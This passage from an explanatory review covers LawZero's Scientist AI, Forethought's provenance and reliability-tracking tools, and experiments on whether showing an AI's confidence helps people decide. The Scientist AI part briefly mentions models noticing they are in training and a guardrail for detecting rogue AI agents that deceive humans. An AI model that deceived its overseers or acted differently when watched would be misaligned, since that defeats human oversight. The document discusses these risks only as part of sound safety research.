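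The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. For example, if the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, a perfectly trained Predictor could approve it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

LawZero's published evidence is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions but reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. It specifies what the source-rewriting software must do, without giving an algorithm. LawZero's research page lists one experiment, in which existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect and locate disturbances that the researchers had made to their internal activations. The result is relevant to whether a model could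 notice that it is in training, but it doesn't test the accuracy of the new design. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### Three objections

Most of the available data are people's statements, so the Predictor may learn what people would say instead of what is true. Suppose the data include centuries of medical books that recommend bloodletting for fevers. A variable labelled "bloodletting cures fevers" could come to track whether doctors endorse the treatment, because that explains the books just as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact must also fit measurements, such as death rates, and what many unconnected authors wrote. A variable with a different hidden meaning would explain less or need a more complicated theory.

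This reply is persuasive for subjects with plenty of measurements but weaker for subjects such as people's motives, where a shared misconception might fit everything on record. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and contradictions. They also concede that the network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in statements and that neither the Explainer nor a user would see.

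Calibration is a harder problem, because nobody can count the right answers when the truth is unknown. The design avoids this in theory by giving the Predictor a mathematical target, the average that follows from the prior and the data. More computation should bring the Predictor closer to that target even if nobody knows the truth. But the target depends on the prior. In the blood pressure example, before the trial, suppose the language used for theories needed two more bits to describe the diet theory. The first theory would then get a weight of 0.8, and the answer would be 74% instead of 50%. The data cannot determine which language is better, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that choosing one is an open question.

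Testers can partly check a system's calibration by asking it questions whose answers they know but it does not. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests training models only on text from before a certain date and asking them about later events. Good calibration on these forecasts would be real evidence, but it would not show that the system stays calibrated on questions that are hard in other ways, such as whether a digital mind is conscious.

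Systems that act may also outcompete ones that only answer. The 2025 paper describes how competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, but argues that much of the benefit of AI doesn't require agents. In research, for example, Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people could carry them out. Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents.

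Bengio said at the launch that the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agents it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with $30 million and planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models before seeking the resources to match the leading companies. Anyone could turn even a successful Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that preventing this takes law and international agreement. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio calls on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI. The objection therefore seems right about what would happen without regulation.

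### Tracing claims and keeping track records

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) starts from the evidence behind a claim and takes no position on how developers should train AI. Two of its five sketches are about how much to trust a statement.

Provenance tracing would let a reader select any claim and see where it came from. Software would split documents into claims and follow each one's citations back to the original data, guessing at likely links where an author cites nothing. It would then rate each claim by the quality of the sources it traced, allowing for conflicts of interest. The results would go into a public database, where people could endorse or dispute each link. An AI answer based on retrieved documents would be easy to trace, and one without sources would count as weak evidence.

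Suppose five news articles report that a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points. The trail might lead from all five to one press release, and from there to a trial with 40 patients. Readers could then see that the articles share one source, instead of having to infer it through copy detection.

Reliability tracking would do something similar for people and organisations. The software would collect someone's public statements, record their dates and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type, and perhaps a note that a company's chief executive is reliable about sales but promises products earlier than they arrive. Forethought suggests giving a vague statement the average score of its plausible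 meanings.

Forethought mentions early prototypes of reliability tracking and sees no obvious technical obstacle to provenance tracing, but it reports no tests of either. The closest working example it describes is community notes on the social network X, which add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. In 2025, programs began writing some of the notes. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result.

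Tracing errors are a bigger concern than cost. If software identifies each link correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it traces a five-link chain without error only 77% of the time.

### How people could game the ratings

A commentator who made ten predictions and got five right could delete four of the wrong ones and appear to be right 83% of the time. Another could get a good record by predicting only what is nearly certain. Forethought proposes recording who deletes statements and who says anything interesting. Deletions are easy to detect if an independent archive saved the originals. How interesting a statement is would be much harder to score, and rewarding it could encourage the bold, careless claims that the tool should discourage. For predictions, it might be better to compare people on the same questions, so that nobody gains by choosing easy ones.

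Groups of authors can inflate provenance ratings by citing one another. Software can find these circles once it has mapped the citations. A fabricated study at the end of an otherwise honest chain is harder to catch, because the trail shows where the data came from but not whether anyone measured them. Language models also make it easy to produce many studies that look independent.

People with poor ratings could attack the tool by calling it biased, launching a rival that rates them more favorably, or suing. Forethought suggests responding to all three by publishing the method, and perhaps the individual assessments, so that others can check them.

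### Earning trust

Forethought expects AI to eventually do most of the work of building such tools. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right ones, and keeping tools accurate where accuracy is hard to verify. A mediocre tool that arrives early could win many users, recommend itself and become hard to replace. Forethought therefore wants tools that outsiders can audit. It suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

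Scientist AI is difficult to audit in this way. Its reliability is supposed to come from how developers train it, and the 2026 paper concedes that consequence invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's answers. Outsiders would need access to the data and the training process, and the skill to judge them. Most users would have to trust whoever inspected them.

With a public evidence trail, anyone can open a link and compare the source with the claim. But people have limited time for this, as lawyers who use AI research assistants have found, and an AI system might draw on 10,000 papers for one conclusion. Auditors could check a random sample of the links and estimate how many are wrong. That audit wouldn't show whether the conclusion follows from the papers, and this step would be the hardest to check if the system were more capable than its users.

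Other researchers recommend combining the two approaches. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google, argues that AI systems should demonstrate competence and make claims that others can test, supported by provenance systems. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one layer that needs independent verification around it. The designs would fit together fairly easily, because Scientist AI's training records would already include the source and date of each statement. A future version could publish those records beside its probabilities. Readers could then check the evidence but would still rely on the training to weight each explanation.

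## Whether people decide better when shown a confidence

Systems attach a confidence to an answer to help people make better decisions. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people the same task with and without the confidence and comparing their decisions. People usually respond to the confidence, but their decisions often don't improve.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers used eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions, choosing each time whether to submit their own answer or a model's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the workers also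 saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The model was well calibrated.

Workers who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when the confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Showing the confidence therefore helped workers trust the model when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

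Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for the model and the workers. When the model's confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own guesses were even less accurate than the model's. Some workers knew a person's marital status, which their version of the model did not use, but that made no clear difference, perhaps because this version was almost as accurate as the full one. With only nine workers in each of eight groups, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

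*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that when the AI's certainty was high, participants felt more confident in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation made no difference.

### What readers infer from a model's wording

Chatbots mostly convey confidence through their wording, if at all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence readers took from a model's text with the confidence in its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives the AUROC for both measures of confidence.

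| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a fairly good internal signal of which answers were wrong, but readers did little better than chance at telling which were. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Another 179 readers gave higher estimates when the phrase expressed more confidence and when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase.

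The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence. They kept only readers' estimates from cases where the phrase happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. But no participant used such a model, and people who did might learn to rely on its phrases more, or to ignore them.

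Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer, but when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

Outside an experiment, readers who doubt an answer can look it up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) let participants do the same, using links and a search panel. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the most uncertain words.

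None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores let people judge the answer without leaving the page. They deliberately used the model's uncertainty estimates uncorrected, and note that such estimates are often overconfident. The result therefore applies to what users of that model would have seen, and is weak evidence about what well-calibrated scores could do.

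### Showing several possible answers

The clearest benefit came from conformal prediction sets, lists of possible answers that are longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 450 people. Each person named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three likeliest answers and 50 saw a conformal set.

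Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often (92% to 98% of the time), yet people with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. The advantage was largest when the conformal set contained a single answer. When the researchers used a less efficient method that made the emotion sets slightly longer, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

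But the model's first choice was right on 67.2% of the emotions, so people who had its help did worse than the model alone. The same happened with names. People with conformal sets beat the model only on the photographs, where people were better than the model even without help.

Cresswell and colleagues also hid which answer the model rated most likely. The trial therefore shows that sets of varying length work better than sets of fixed length, but not that they work better than one answer with a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't settle the best way for a person to use a set. A reader who sees "B or C" knows that the right answer is probably one of them, but not how much more likely B is than C.

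Longer lists may not help experts much either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points with a standard answer and by 2.5 with a list of alternative diagnoses, but chance could explain both gains. The lists had no conformal guarantee, so the comparison is loose.

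### When two are worse than the better one

An assistant can help people and still leave them less accurate than the assistant alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

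A likely reason is that people who know more than the program can spot its mistakes, while people who know less sometimes overrule it when it is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an extreme case, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Physicians who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

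Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the earlier review found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

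The newer analysis also found that people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. This is consistent with the 2024 result, because people can improve a lot by following a better AI and still do worse than the AI alone. This should become more common as models improve. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. Both analyses pool many kinds of help, so neither isolates the effect of displaying a confidence.

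### Who notices a wrong answer

Experiments with professionals support the idea that people need knowledge of their own to judge a system's estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed invented breast imaging cases alongside a language model's estimate of cancer risk. They recommended the right next step 84.0% of the time when the estimate fitted the case, but 67.3% of the time when it conflicted with the case. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The published percentages imply that less experienced residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%.

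Experience also seems to help people judge their own reliability when AI assists them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, AI support made dental students, general dentists and radiologists more confident in their readings of early tooth decay, whether those readings were right or wrong. Confidence became a poorer guide to which readings were correct among the students and general dentists, while the radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between correct and incorrect readings.

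General training about AI may be a weak substitute for knowing the subject. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after they had taken AI-literacy training.

Showing uncertainty may at least save experts time. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that nine physicians took an average of 38.6 seconds to review a program's outlines of diseased tissue when they could see its uncertainty, and 45.2 seconds when they could not. They also trusted the outlines more when the uncertainty was shown. Faster review and greater trust are useful if the outlines are good, but harmful if they lead physicians to miss errors.

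### Sending the least certain cases to a person

A company can let the system answer most questions and refer the least certain ones to staff, instead of showing a person every confidence. Suppose an airline's assistant answers 1,000 refund questions and gets 850 right. It is right on 740 of the 800 questions it is most confident about, but on only 110 of the other 200. The airline can refer those 200 to one of two clerks.

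| | Right on the least certain 200 | Right on the other 800 | Right on all 1,000, working alone | Right on all 1,000, with referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 110 | 740 | 850 | – |
| Clerk A | 150 | 640 | 790 | 890 |
| Clerk B | 100 | 760 | 860 | 840 |

Clerk A is less accurate than the assistant overall, yet referral to A raises total accuracy from 85% to 89%. A might know about unusual fares that the assistant's documents don't cover. Clerk B is more accurate than the assistant overall, yet referral to B lowers the total to 84%, because B finds the same questions difficult. Zhang and colleagues' workers were in a similar position. The change in accuracy is

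share referred × (person's accuracy on those cases − system's accuracy on those cases),

which is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.55) = +0.04 for A and 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.55) = −0.01 for B. An airline therefore has to test its staff on the questions it plans to refer. Their average accuracy on all questions can be misleading.

How well referral works also depends on how well the confidence ranks answers. If the assistant's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the 200 questions would be like a random sample. The assistant would have been right on about 170 of them and Clerk A on about 158, so total accuracy would fall to 83.8%.

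Calibration also matters if the airline refers every answer below a fixed confidence, such as 80%, instead of always referring the least confident 20%. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines whether stated confidence can be used to decide when to refer brain scans to a doctor. It cites audits in which models' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 82% and 97%. With an 80% cutoff, many of those errors would not be referred to a doctor.

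These calculations assume that people decide a referred case as they would have decided it without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each clinician treated nine cases, based on real records, of hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease could be the cause, and each condition required its own treatment. The clinicians handled the first three cases without the AI model. For the other six, one group saw all of the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones.

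The table covers only the decisions for which the program withheld its prediction, or would have done.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI with wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI with those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases for which they saw a prediction. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed only 2 percentage points more than without AI, compared with 13 for the rest, but the study was too small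 to confirm this difference.

The drop from 62% to 55% in right decisions could be due to chance, unlike the rise in missed treatments. If Clerk A's accuracy also fell by 7 points, A would get 136 of the 200 referred questions right instead of 150, and total accuracy would be 87.6% instead of 89%. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to use its own confidence, so it would show more wrong predictions.

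The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening was much larger and had better results. Software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the trial included 105,915 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44.2% less reading to do, without a significant increase in false positives. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

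At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, even those with low scores, and the software also supported the radiologists as they read. The trial therefore shows that the whole arrangement worked, but not how much of the gain came from sending the riskiest cases to a second reader.

### Does a "verified" label reduce checking?

A label such as "verified" could lead people to stop checking answers that are still sometimes wrong. Apparently no published experiment has shown people the same AI answers with and without such a label and counted how often they check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that few studies have directly examined whether consumers check what a company's AI adviser tells them.

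The closest evidence comes from a British university course. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes podcasts, questions and study guides that a language model produced and a named teaching assistant corrected. The material was labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use the material, but said they still examined it critically. This evidence is weak because it relies on a research assistant's notes of what students said about themselves, and no group received the same material without the label. Exam marks improved, mostly among the weakest students, but the extra material could explain the improvement, so it isn't evidence that the label had an effect.

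Other studies suggest that many people do little checking even when there is no label. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. Those who expected the tool to save them more time were more willing to accept its output this way. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted a chatbot's answers unchecked or asked the same chatbot to confirm them.

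Villavicencio and colleagues found that a display about reliability led people to click fewer links without making them more accurate, which makes the worry more plausible. Less checking isn't always bad, since verification is meant to save readers that work, and students can sensibly trust a definition that a tutor has corrected. But a label is dangerous when it covers less than readers assume. Amazon's rule checker, for example, approved some wrong answers in testing, so a customer who read "valid" as "true" would sometimes be misled.

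A more specific label might reduce that risk, for example "matches our refund page, which staff reviewed on March 3", with a link to the relevant sentence. Nobody appears to have tested this wording either, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that features of an answer meant to encourage scrutiny have more reliable effects when they make checking easier.
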